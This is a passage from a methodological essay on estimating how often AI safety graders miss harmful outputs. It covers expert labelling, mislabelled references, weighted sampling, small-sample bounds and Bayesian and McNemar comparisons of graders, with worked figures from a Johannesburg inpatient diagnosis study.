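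Jafari and colleagues are also sceptical of settling disagreements by discussion. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and more discussion might produce conformity rather than better judgement. The interviews suggested that the psychiatrists understood the instructions but held different views of good care. Discussion can find the correct answer only if there is one, and as one psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers would rather have experts declare their clinical approach in advance, keep the ratings separate, and send the most disputed replies for closer human review.

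There is still a good case for consensus labels. Calculating a severe error rate requires a definite list of harmful outputs, and some disagreements come from oversights that a colleague can correct. In one Johannesburg case, the panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis listed it. Someone checking the score separately might well have noticed. Poor agreement is not inevitable in mental health either, since the clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) were generally consistent with one another when they rated conversations about suicide risk.

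The argument against consensus is most convincing for qualities such as empathy and disclaimers, where the Stanford psychiatrists disagreed most, and less convincing for a wrong drug dose. Either way, averaging scores is a poor choice for severe harm. If three experts score a reply 1, 5 and 5, the average is 3.7, which counts as safe at a cut-off of 3 even though one expert thinks the reply could kill someone.

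A sensible compromise is to collect separate ratings, let the experts discuss them to correct factual slips, and keep both the original ratings and any disagreement that remains. The researchers can then calculate the severe error rate under several rules for how many experts must call an output harmful. Suppose at least one of three experts calls 60 outputs harmful, a majority call 40 harmful, and all three call 20 harmful. If the grader passes 15, 6 and 1 of these respectively, its severe error rate is 25%, 15% or 5%, depending on the rule. A developer would learn that the grader catches nearly all the outputs that every expert calls harmful, and that the experts disagree about most of the ones it misses.

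### The Johannesburg tie-breaker test

Experts can agree and still be wrong. In Johannesburg, the re-score panels could not check the primary panel's diagnoses, because they had to accept them as correct. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* describes a separate check, in which the two most senior panels diagnosed 20 of the 300 cases again, ten in internal medicine and ten in paediatrics. The researchers had picked the cases in which the AI models' diagnoses conflicted most with the primary panel's, and the senior physicians could see both.

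The jury of AI graders then scored the original panels, the ward and ten AI models against the senior physicians' diagnoses. The score gave 40% of the weight to diagnostic accuracy, 40% to patient safety and 20% to the list of alternative diagnoses. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels, although one caption in the paper gives the number as seven, which doesn't match the scores beneath it. GPT-5.1 came first with 3.29 out of 5, while the panels scored 2.57 and the ward 2.25. The researchers conclude that a meaningful fraction of the models' apparent failures may have been failures of the panels.

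That is plausible for these 20 cases, but they are weak evidence about the other 280. The researchers chose the 20 because the models and the panel disagreed so strongly, and a panel's mistakes are easiest to find in such cases. Even if the panels had been wrong in all 20, that would be 7% of the full set, and their error rate on the rest would still be unknown. Measuring how often the panels were wrong would require a random sample of cases.

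The nine models' results are also not independent evidence. The researchers selected cases in which nearly all the models scored badly against the panel, so whenever the senior physicians rejected the panel's diagnosis in favour of the models', most of the models gained at once. The count also overstates the statistical evidence. The probability of being better than the original panels exceeded 95% for only two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It was between 74% and 90% for six others and below 50% for the last two.

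The senior physicians also saw the competing diagnoses before giving their own, so the models' answers may have influenced them. The test would be stronger if the physicians gave their own diagnoses first. Three AI graders produced the scores, and all three were among the ten models tested, though Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that the graders favoured their own diagnoses.

### How wrong labels change the severe error rate

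Suppose the experts label 1,000 outputs harmful, but 100 of them are really harmless. A grader passes 2% of truly harmful outputs and 90% of harmless ones (a specificity of 90%). It therefore passes 18 of the 900 harmful outputs and 90 of the 100 harmless ones. All 108 count as misses because the experts labelled them harmful, so the grader's apparent miss rate is 10.8%, more than five times its true rate of 2%.

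In general, let *e* be the share of the outputs labelled harmful that are really harmless, *m* the grader's true miss rate and *s* its specificity. Then:

apparent severe error rate = (1 − e) × m + e × s

The table shows the result for a good grader and a poor one, both with a specificity of 90%.

| Share wrongly labelled harmful (e) | Apparent rate if the true rate is 2% | Apparent rate if the true rate is 30% |
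|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 30.6% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 33.0% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 36.0% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 42.0% |

Wrong labels lower the measured performance of good graders the most. They also make a grader look better when it raises more false alarms. With *e* at 10% and a true miss rate of 2%, a grader with a specificity of only 55% would have an apparent miss rate of 7.3%, lower than the 10.8% of the more accurate grader.

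Even careful experts can produce a high *e* when harm is rare. Suppose 3% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and experts recognise 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flag 1% of the rest. They would flag 270 harmful outputs and 97 harmless ones, so *e* would be 97/367, or 26%. If 30% of the outputs were harmful, the same experts would have an *e* of about 2.5%.

If a second review provides an estimate of *e*, the formula can be turned around to estimate the true rate:

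m = (apparent rate − e × s) ÷ (1 − e)

Both versions assume that the experts and the grader make their mistakes independently. Among truly harmless outputs, the grader must be as likely to pass those the experts mislabelled as those they labelled correctly, and the same must hold among truly harmful outputs. Statisticians call this conditional independence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same assumption to correct for imperfect human labels. Without a correction, comparing a grader with human labels measures its agreement with the annotator rather than its accuracy.

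This assumption will often not hold. Both the experts and the grader may wrongly flag a harmless reply because it mentions an overdose. If the grader passes only half of the harmless outputs that the experts wrongly flagged, the apparent rate in the first example is 6.8% instead of 10.8%.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous because they make a grader look safer than it is. Suppose 100 outputs are harmful, and the experts recognise 80 and overlook 20. The grader misses 2 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. Its apparent severe error rate is 2 out of 80, or 2.5%, but its true rate is 17 out of 100, or 17%. The 20 overlooked outputs are left out of the calculation because the experts labelled them safe. If the grader had missed the same proportion of both groups, the experts' oversights would have made the sample smaller without biasing the rate.

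The Johannesburg design makes shared mistakes likely, because the AI graders were given the primary panel's diagnosis as the truth. If the panel and the AI both overlooked a disease, the panel and the graders would probably score the AI's diagnosis as safe. If the panel was wrong and the AI was right, the panel and the graders would probably mark the AI down, and a harmless diagnosis would count as a caught harm. Both kinds of mistake tend to make the severe error rate look lower. The tuberculosis case had the opposite effect, because the panel misread the AI's diagnosis, at least one grader did not, and the result counted as a miss. Each grader had only three to seven misses, so one mislabeled case like this can change the rate noticeably.

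A second review can find some of the experts' labelling errors, but it should cover more than the disputed outputs. Rechecking just the grader's misses can lower the severe error rate but not raise it, because it removes wrong labels that count against the grader and leaves those that count in its favour. In a fair recheck, reviewers examine random samples of the misses, the harmful outputs that the grader caught and the outputs that the experts labelled safe, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

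## Choosing which outputs the experts label

When harm is rare, most expert labels go to harmless outputs, which add nothing to an estimate of the severe error rate. The rate is the share of harmful outputs that the AI grader passes, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many harmful outputs are in the sample. A sample of 100 labelled outputs with 50 harmful ones gives a much better estimate than a sample of 1,000 with 10. Researchers therefore try to show experts more harmful outputs, but most methods for doing this also change the rate they measure.

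### How many harmful outputs are needed

A grader that catches every harmful output in a sample may still have a true severe error rate above zero, because the sample may not have included the kind of output it misses. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of catching all *n* harmful outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a true rate of 5%, that chance first drops below 5% at 59 outputs (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485), so catching 59 out of 59 harmful outputs shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 harmful outputs without a miss.

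*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. If none of *n* patients has had the complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. For graders, the shortcut gives 60 harmful outputs for an upper limit of 5% and 300 for a limit of 1%, almost the same as the exact answers.

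If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample needs 2,950 labels to contain 59 harmful outputs on average. Clinicians averaged 7.3 minutes per item on the hospital summaries described earlier, so labeling 2,950 outputs at that pace would take about 360 hours. Because the number of harmful outputs found varies by chance, a team that wants a 95% chance of finding at least 59 would need about 3,600 labels.

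Each miss raises the requirement:

| Misses found | Harmful outputs needed to show a rate below 5% | Random labels at 2% prevalence | Harmful outputs needed to show a rate below 1% | Random labels at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 299 | 14,950 |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 473 | 23,650 |
| 2 | 124 | 6,200 | 628 | 31,400 |

The smallest sample is often a poor choice, because a good grader can easily fail the test. A grader with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 harmful outputs. A better test uses a larger sample and allows a few misses, with the number allowed set before labelling starts.

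The same arithmetic shows how little a small sample can establish. The re-score panels in Johannesburg judged about 12 harmful diagnoses. Even with no severe errors, their true error rate could have been as high as 22%. The AI graders judged about 95, so the same result would have capped their true rate at 3%. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a way of making audio chatbots refuse harmful requests, has a larger sample. People labelled 500 responses and found 186 unsafe. The grader missed three of these, or 1.6%, and the data rule out a true rate above about 4%.

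### Finding more harmful outputs

Outputs for experts to label can come from difficult or adversarial prompts. The Johannesburg team found its 161 disputed cases by scoring how safe the models' diagnoses would be if the ward's diagnosis were correct, then taking the cases with the lowest average scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* reports that all ten models it tested did worse on these cases than on the near-random ones, though only by 0.1 to 0.2 points on most scales.

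Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the grader, so the measured miss rate can depend heavily on which outputs are sampled. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automated grader that flagged answers containing unsupported claims. The answers came from six models, which were asked about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. In a sample that deliberately included many difficult answers, the grader missed 58 of 169 unsupported claims (34%). In a sample balanced across models and prompts, it missed 4 of 124 (3%). The reference labels came from another AI model, so neither figure is a miss rate against human experts. A hard sample is good for discovering how a grader fails, but it can't show how often the grader fails in ordinary use.

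Weaker models are another source of harmful outputs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models with their safety training removed and versions retrained to refuse harmful requests. The grader flagged about 85% of responses from the unaligned models and 10% from the best-trained ones. At those rates, collecting 59 flagged responses would take about 70 responses from the unaligned models or 600 from the best-trained ones. But a grader can probably catch an unaligned model complying with a dangerous request more easily than a careful model making a subtle mistake, so a severe error rate measured on the weaker model could be too low for the stronger one.

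Researchers can also plant errors in good outputs, which gives them as many harmful outputs as they want without asking experts to search for them. The drawback is that the share of errors graders catch depends on which errors the researchers choose to plant. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, six AI graders with access to the full record flagged 99% of the planted errors in which a number had the wrong unit, but only 49% of those in which the agent misreported a value from the patient's record. Across all 416 planted errors, they flagged about 84%.

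That average comes from a mix in which most of the eight fault types have 60 examples each. Misreported values make up 14% of the planted faults. If they made up half and the other types kept their proportions, the graders would miss about 30% of the faults. The mix in real use is unknown, but a rule-based check of the agents' unmodified runs gives some indication. It most often found missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and actions that the agent reported but never submitted. Planted errors are therefore most useful for comparing detection across types of error, since an overall rate requires an estimate of how often each type occurs.

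### Sampling by the grader's own verdict

The easiest way to find harmful outputs is to run the grader on every output, then send experts a sample of those it flagged and a sample of those it passed. This is efficient, but the raw severe error rate from such a sample can be badly wrong.

Kumar and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 responses it had classified as unsafe and 100 it had classified as safe, so that safe responses would not dominate the sample. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settled their disagreements.

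| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: unsafe** | 99 | 13 | 112 |
| **People: safe** | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The severe error rate depends on how many passed and how many flagged outputs the researchers choose for the experts to label. In their sample, the grader missed 13 of the 112 harmful outputs, or 12%. Suppose the grader passes 90% of all outputs. Out of 1,000, it would pass 900 and flag 100. If 13% of the passed outputs and 99% of the flagged outputs are harmful, the grader misses 117 harmful outputs and catches 99. The severe error rate is then 117 out of 216, or 54%.

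The raw figure is too low here because the sample contains far too many flagged outputs, and every harmful output among those is a caught harm. In general, let *q* be the share of all outputs that the grader calls safe, *a* the share of those that experts judge harmful, and *b* the share of the flagged outputs that experts judge harmful. Then:

severe error rate = q × a ÷ (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

The experts' labels provide *a* and *b*, while *q* comes from counting the grader's verdicts on all the outputs or on a random sample of them. Any study that samples by verdict should report *q*, because nobody can calculate the severe error rate without it.

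Kumar and colleagues report how often the grader flagged each group of models, so the formula can be applied to each:

| Outputs | Share the grader calls safe | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned models | 15% | 2% |
| The 200 labelled responses | 50% | 12% |
| Models with standard safety training | 77% | 30% |
| Models with the new training method | 90% | 54% |

The table uses the same 13% and 99% in every row, which is probably wrong. Passed responses from a well-trained model may be harmful less often than those from an unaligned one. If only 3% of them were harmful, the last figure would be 21% instead of 54%. Reliable rates would require separate label counts for each group. The 54% is best read as an example of how far off the raw rate can be, since the labels are consistent with anything from a very good grader to a very poor one.

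The grader's headline agreement with people, 93%, comes from the same evenly split sample. With 90% of outputs passed, it would be 88%.

When outputs are sampled by verdict and *q* is high, most of the labels should go to the passed outputs, because they contribute most of the uncertainty. With 13 harmful responses among 100 passed responses, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 8% to 21%, which at a *q* of 90% gives a severe error rate between 41% and 66%. The flagged responses add very little uncertainty because nearly all of them were harmful. For these results, the most precise split of 200 labels would have been roughly 190 passed responses and 10 flagged ones. The best split isn't known in advance, but a small pilot sample from each group would show where more labels are needed.

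The worst arrangement is to have experts review only the outputs the grader flags, because they never see the harmful outputs it passes. This is a natural way to run a screening system, since it saves the most work, but it shows only how many flags are false alarms.

### Sampling with a separate risk score

A score from a different model can also guide the sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates the share of views that go to content breaking the site's rules. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and items with higher scores and more views are more likely to be sampled. A small constant in the formula gives even the items that look safest some chance of selection. The team then weights each sampled item by one divided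 by its probability of selection, so an item that was a tenth as likely to be selected as another counts ten times as much.

Grouping outputs by score also works. Choi and colleagues group them by the confidence the model reported in its answer, sample at random within each group, and weight each group by its share of all outputs. The confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because it only defines the groups. To estimate a severe error rate, researchers must weight the counts of misses and harmful outputs before dividing the first by the second.

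Consider 100,000 outputs, of which a risk score marks 5,000 as high-risk. Experts label 500 from the high-risk group and 500 from the rest.

| | High-risk group | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Outputs represented by each label | 10 | 190 |
| Harmful outputs found | 100 | 5 |
| Missed by the grader | 5 | 2 |

The grader missed 7 of the 105 harmful outputs in the sample, a raw rate of 6.7%. Weighting gives 5 × 10 + 2 × 190 = 430 misses out of 100 × 10 + 5 × 190 = 1,950 harmful outputs, so the severe error rate is about 22%. The weighted rate is higher because the grader missed 5% of the harmful outputs that looked dangerous but 40% of those that looked ordinary, which make up about half of all harmful outputs.

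The sample contains 105 harmful outputs, where 1,000 random labels would have found about 20. But the estimate is much less precise than it would be with 105 equally weighted harmful outputs, because it depends heavily on the five from the low-risk group. Dobi and colleagues monitor this problem with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The effective sample size of the 105 harmful outputs is 20, so the risk score has not made the estimate more precise than random sampling would have.

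A better risk score, one that put 90% of the harm in the high-risk group, would raise the effective sample size of the same 1,000 labels to about 70 harmful outputs. Dobi and colleagues recommend trying the sampling with and without the score for a few days, then relying on the score only as much as needed to find enough violations. Relying on it more makes the weights more uneven and the estimate less precise.

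### Several outputs from one case

The calculations so far assume that each harmful output is an independent test of the grader. Outputs about the same patient or from the same prompt are usually not independent. In the Johannesburg stroke case, the graders didn't know the patient's age. If the panel had scored ten AI diagnoses of that patient, the graders might have made the same mistake on several of them.

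A standard formula expresses the loss. If each case supplies *m* harmful outputs and the misses within a case have a correlation of ρ, then *n* harmful outputs are worth about:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a team has 300 harmful outputs, ten from each of 30 patients, with a correlation of 0.5 within each patient. These provide about as much information as 55 independent outputs. If the grader missed none of them, the team could conclude that the severe error rate is below about 5%. With 300 independent outputs, it could have concluded that the rate is below 1%.

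The Johannesburg study largely avoids this problem because its panels scored at most two diagnoses per patient. Rouillard and colleagues report that the AI graders then scored 3,334 diagnoses of the same 300 patients, about 11 per patient. If experts labelled that larger set, each extra diagnosis would provide far less information than a new patient would. Labelling the extra diagnoses might still be worthwhile, since the panel has to study each patient's record only once.

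When a sample contains several outputs per case, researchers can calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole cases. They draw cases at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original sample, include every output from each case drawn, and recalculate the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* has 32,112 verdicts from only 162 clinical tasks, so it calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. Resampling individual verdicts would have made the results look far more precise than they are.

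This method fails when the grader has made no misses, because every resample also has zero misses and the interval has no width. The correlation can't be estimated either. A cautious alternative is to count cases instead of outputs. In the example above, this gives 30 independent tests and an upper limit of about 10%.

### Whether the rate holds for other outputs

A severe error rate measured on one set of outputs can apply to another set with a different prevalence of harm. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate a grader's accuracy separately on answers that people judged correct and answers they judged incorrect, so the labelled sample does not need the same mix of the two as the answers graded in use. The method works if incorrect answers are as hard for the grader to recognise in the labelled sample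 as in use, and the same is true of correct answers.

That condition often fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that a grader's reliability is rarely uniform, and that a single pair of error rates combines results from easy and difficult outputs. The overall severe error rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of output, weighted by each kind's share of the harmful outputs. A grader that misses 5% of harmful replies in English and 30% of those in other languages has an overall rate of 7.5% when 90% of the harmful replies are in English, and 17.5% when half are.

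Limited evidence suggests that AI graders are less accurate on text that is not in English. Rouillard and colleagues cite an assessment of clinical AI in Rwanda in which automated graders did markedly worse on text in Kinyarwanda. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three AI graders were 7 to 11 percentage points less accurate on non-English items. But there were only 36 of these items, and the standard error for each grader was at least 6.9 points, so none of the differences is established on its own.

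There is stronger evidence that the model being graded matters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares AI graders with human labels on responses from several models under several kinds of adversarial attack. Many graders performed close to random guessing on some combinations of model and attack, and graders validated on one model's responses did worse on other models' responses. Each combination had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so a change in prevalence can't explain the result. Accuracy also varied with the subject of the response.

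Even the wording of a prompt may affect the miss rate. In Crayton's balanced sample, the grader missed 3 of 10 unsupported claims under one type of follow-up prompt and 1 of 114 under the other five. These numbers are too small to establish the size of the difference, but the overall miss rate of 3% would be a poor guide for someone who planned to use mainly the first type.

Crayton recommends a new check whenever the prompts, the models being graded, the grader or the sampling method changes. By Crayton's calculation, detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 outputs in each setting. The same calculation applies to severe error rates, but all 292 outputs must be harmful. If 2% of outputs are harmful, experts would have to label about 14,600 random outputs per setting to find that many. A team that can't label that many can still label a smaller sample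 in the new setting and use the upper limit from that sample alone, without assuming that the old rate still holds.

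## Estimating the rate and comparing graders

A severe error rate of 4 misses in 95 harmful outputs comes from one sample, and another sample of the same size would probably give a different number. A developer needs to know how far off the rate could be before relying on it. To choose between two graders, the developer also needs to know how likely it is that the one with fewer observed misses has the lower true error rate.

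The beta-binomial model can both estimate a grader's severe error rate and compare graders. Rouillard and colleagues used it to compare their jury of AI graders with physicians in Johannesburg, and reported a 96.3% probability that the jury has the lower severe error rate. That result is easy to reproduce but worth testing, because the physicians made only about two severe errors.

### From a count of misses to a range of rates

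Suppose a grader has a true severe error rate of *r* and misses each harmful output with that probability, independently of the others. The probability of exactly *x* misses among *n* harmful outputs is then:

P(x misses) = C(n, x) × rˣ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose *x* outputs from *n*.

After the experts and the grader have finished, *x* and *n* are known and *r* is not. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible *r* by multiplying its prior probability by the formula above, then rescaling so that the total is one. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so it is the same for every *r* and drops out in the rescaling. C(n, x) drops out for the same reason. That leaves:

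posterior probability of r ∝ rˣ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ˣ

This is the shape of a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a density proportional to rᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a ÷ (a + b). Matching the exponents gives a posterior of Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), with a mean of (1 + x) ÷ (n + 2). The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), which has the same effect as adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary caught harm to the data.

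The jury's 4 misses in 95 harmful diagnoses give Beta(5, 92), and the re-score panels' 2 misses in 12 give Beta(3, 11). The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the distribution, and most spreadsheets can calculate both with an inverse beta function. All the Johannesburg calculations that follow are approximate because they use the reconstructed counts.

| Evaluator | Misses | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
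|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3 of 95 | 4.1% | 1% to 9% |
| Jury | 4 of 95 | 5.2% | 2% to 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 of 95 | 6.2% | 2% to 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 95 | 8.2% | 4% to 14% |
| Re-score panels | 2 of 12 | 21.4% | 5% to 45% |

The more familiar method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the re-score panels, this gives an interval from −4% to 38%, which includes impossible negative rates. For a grader with no misses, the interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero.

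Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the standard-error method on simulated datasets with between 3 and 100 items. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the method for large samples.) Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the beta distribution were accurate at every size, as were Wilson intervals, which use a non-Bayesian formula available in standard software. Here, the Wilson intervals are 1.7% to 10.3% for the jury and 4.7% to 44.8% for the re-score panels, almost the same as the beta intervals.

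### The probability that the jury misses less often

The simplest way to compare two rates is by simulation. Each of 100,000 rounds draws one random value from Beta(5, 92) for the jury and one from Beta(3, 11) for the panels. The share of rounds in which the panels' value is larger estimates the posterior probability that their true rate is higher.

There are also exact formulas for comparing two beta distributions. *Exact Calculation of Beta Inequalities* (Cook, 2005) derives closed forms, and *Formulas for Bayesian A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) gives sums that a short program can evaluate for experiments comparing two versions of something, such as a web page.

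One version of the sum is easy to derive. If the jury's rate were exactly *j*, the probability that a value from Beta(3, 11) exceeds *j* would equal the probability of at most 2 misses in 13 outputs, each missed with probability *j*. The jury's rate is uncertain, so this has to be averaged over Beta(5, 92). The answer is therefore the probability that the jury, given its record so far, would miss at most 2 of 13 new harmful outputs:

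P(panels' rate > jury's rate) = sum over i = 0, 1, 2 of C(13, i) × B(5 + i, 105 − i) ÷ B(5, 92)

where B(a, b) = (a − 1)! × (b − 1)! ÷ (a + b − 1)!.

The three terms are 52.3%, 32.7% and 11.4%, which add up to 96.4%. The published figure is 96.3%. A simulation with 10,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so random variation could easily explain the difference.

The same formula supports reconstructing the panels' count as 2 of 12, since 1 of 6 would give 94.8% and 3 of 18 would give 97.5%. A figure in the paper also rules out 3 of 18. It shows the nine harmful diagnoses on which anyone made a severe error, and the re-score panels had scored only two of them, so they cannot have made three errors.

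The probability that the panels have a higher rate than the individual grader is 98% for o3, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer planning to use Gemini alone could not rely on the jury's figure.

### How much the result depends on the prior

The flat prior pulls every estimate towards 50%, and its effect is larger when there are fewer cases. It raises the panels' rate, based on 12 harmful diagnoses, from an observed 16.7% to a posterior mean of 21.4%, while the jury's rate, based on 95, rises only from 4.2% to 5.2%. The prior therefore widens the gap between them by about four percentage points.

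A flat prior also implies a 50% chance that experienced physicians make a severe error on more than half of harmful diagnoses, which is hard to believe. A Beta(1, 9) prior has a mean of 10% and puts very little probability on rates above 50%. Using it for both evaluators gives posteriors of Beta(5, 100) for the jury and Beta(3, 19) for the panels. The probability that the panels' rate is higher then falls to 91%, and the odds fall from about 27 to 1 to about 10 to 1.

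Bowyer and colleagues defend flat priors by arguing that the data alone should determine the error bars and that any other prior needs justification. Their argument is reasonable when there are enough data to outweigh the prior. Two misses in 12 outputs are not enough, so it is best to report the result under both a flat prior and an alternative.

Fisher's exact test needs no explicit prior. It takes the total of six misses in 107 verdicts as given and calculates the probability that at least two of the six would fall among the panels' 12 verdicts if the misses were spread at random across all the verdicts. The one-sided p-value is 0.13, well above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

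Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by the statistician Altham that explains the apparent conflict between a posterior probability of 96.4% and a p-value of 0.13. Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian comparison whose priors favour a high error rate for the apparently better evaluator and a low rate for the apparently worse one. Here, that means adding one imaginary miss to the jury's record and one imaginary caught harm to the panels'. The posterior probability that the panels' rate is higher is then 86.6%, and the remaining 13.4% is exactly the p-value.

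| Priors | Jury's mean rate | Panels' mean rate | Probability that the panels' rate is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) for both | 5.2% | 21.4% | 96.4% |
| Beta(1, 9) for both | 4.8% | 13.6% | 90.8% |
| Equivalent of Fisher's test | 5.2% | 15.4% | 86.6% |

Fisher's test is too cautious in small samples, so the last row is probably too low. But adding or removing a single imaginary output changes the answer by ten percentage points, which should not happen when the evidence is strong.

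### Comparing graders on the same outputs

The comparison so far treats the two graders' results as separate samples. Researchers usually run several graders on the same outputs, though, which allows a more precise comparison. If one grader misses a harmful output and another catches it, differences between outputs can't explain the disagreement.

Suppose two graders score the same 200 harmful outputs:

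| | Grader B misses | Grader B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A misses** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Grader A catches** | 17 | 163 | 180 |
| **Total** | 32 | 168 | 200 |

Grader A's severe error rate is 10% and grader B's is 16%. The difference of six percentage points comes entirely from the 22 outputs on which the graders disagreed, called discordant pairs. The 15 outputs that both missed and the 163 that both caught add the same amount to each rate, so they don't affect the difference.

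McNemar's test uses only these discordant pairs. If the graders were equally good, each pair would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. For example, *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compared two methods on 20 tasks. One method succeeded on eight tasks where the other failed, and failed on one where the other succeeded. The test ignores the remaining 11 tasks, on which both methods had the same result. Nine coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1 about 3.9% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.039.

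For the two graders, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 is 1.7%. A standard test that ignores the pairing and compares 20 of 200 with 32 of 200 gives a p-value of 0.07, so only the paired test finds a clear difference.

Based on simulations of many methods, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a variant called the mid-p test for samples below 100. The exact test is slightly too cautious with few pairs, so the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the two graders, it would give a p-value of 0.011.

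To estimate the size of the difference, which a p-value doesn't measure, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the total, then applies the usual standard-error formula. In the example, the interval puts grader B's rate between 1 and 11 percentage points above A's.

The Bayesian version needs a prior for the probabilities of four outcomes: both miss, only A misses, only B misses, and both catch. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes and is just as easy to update. A Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior treats all combinations of the four probabilities as equally likely. Adding each outcome's observed count to its 1 gives the posterior, Dirichlet(16, 6, 18, 164).

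Grader B's true rate is higher if "only B misses" is more probable than "only A misses". Under this posterior, B's share of the disagreements follows Beta(18, 6) and has a 99.5% probability of exceeding one half. Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent would give about 96%.

Bowyer and colleagues apply the same Dirichlet prior to a different set of four outcomes, the cells of the table that compares a grader with experts. Their own method for paired comparisons is more complicated, and Arawjo found that it becomes less reliable above about 125 items.

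Pairing also reduces the number of outputs that researchers need. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of AI models on a public leaderboard where every model answers the same questions. The standard formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. Pairing reduces the number needed by a factor of roughly 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results, so it helps most when the graders tend to miss the same outputs.

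For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates *p* and *q*, Kotawala's formula for the number of shared outputs is:

N = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))] ÷ (p − q)²

For severe error rates, N counts only harmful outputs. Kotawala warns against the common shortcut of multiplying the per-group sample size from a standard calculator by 1 − ρ. With several popular tools, this gives only about half the required number.

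The Johannesburg graders are a real example of how pairing helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 7 severe errors and o3 made 3 on the same 95 harmful diagnoses. If we treat these as separate samples, there is an 89% probability that Gemini's rate is higher. But the paper also reports that the errors of all three AI graders fell on eight diagnoses. Gemini missed seven of them, so o3 missed at most one that Gemini caught. The discordant pairs, meaning the diagnoses that only one of these two graders missed, therefore split either 4 to 0 or 5 to 1, with Gemini missing more.

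With the Dirichlet prior, the probability that Gemini's rate is higher is 97% for the first split and 94% for the second. McNemar's exact test gives two-sided p-values of 0.13 and 0.22. Pairing strengthens the evidence that o3's rate is lower, but four to six disagreements are too few to settle which grader has the lower rate.

### The diagnoses that both the jury and the physicians scored

The re-score panels' 12 harmful diagnoses are among the jury's 95, so the samples in the published comparison overlap, and the paper's figure shows how the panels and the AI graders did on the shared cases. The panels scored two of the nine diagnoses in the figure, and if they made two severe errors, they missed both. The AI graders between them missed eight of the nine, so only the panels missed the ninth. At least one AI grader missed the other diagnosis that the panels got wrong, and none missed any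 of the other ten shared diagnoses.

On the 12 shared diagnoses, the panels made two severe errors. The jury made one if its average score was also wrong on the diagnosis that an AI grader missed, and none otherwise. The table gives the probability that the panels' rate is higher than the jury's in each case.

| Data and method | If the jury missed one | If the jury missed none |
|---|---|---|
| 12 shared diagnoses, treated as separate samples | 70% | 89% |
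| 12 shared diagnoses, paired | 75% | 88% |
| All 95 diagnoses, paired where possible | 96% | 98% |
| The same, with a prior that expects miss rates near 10% | 91% | 94% |

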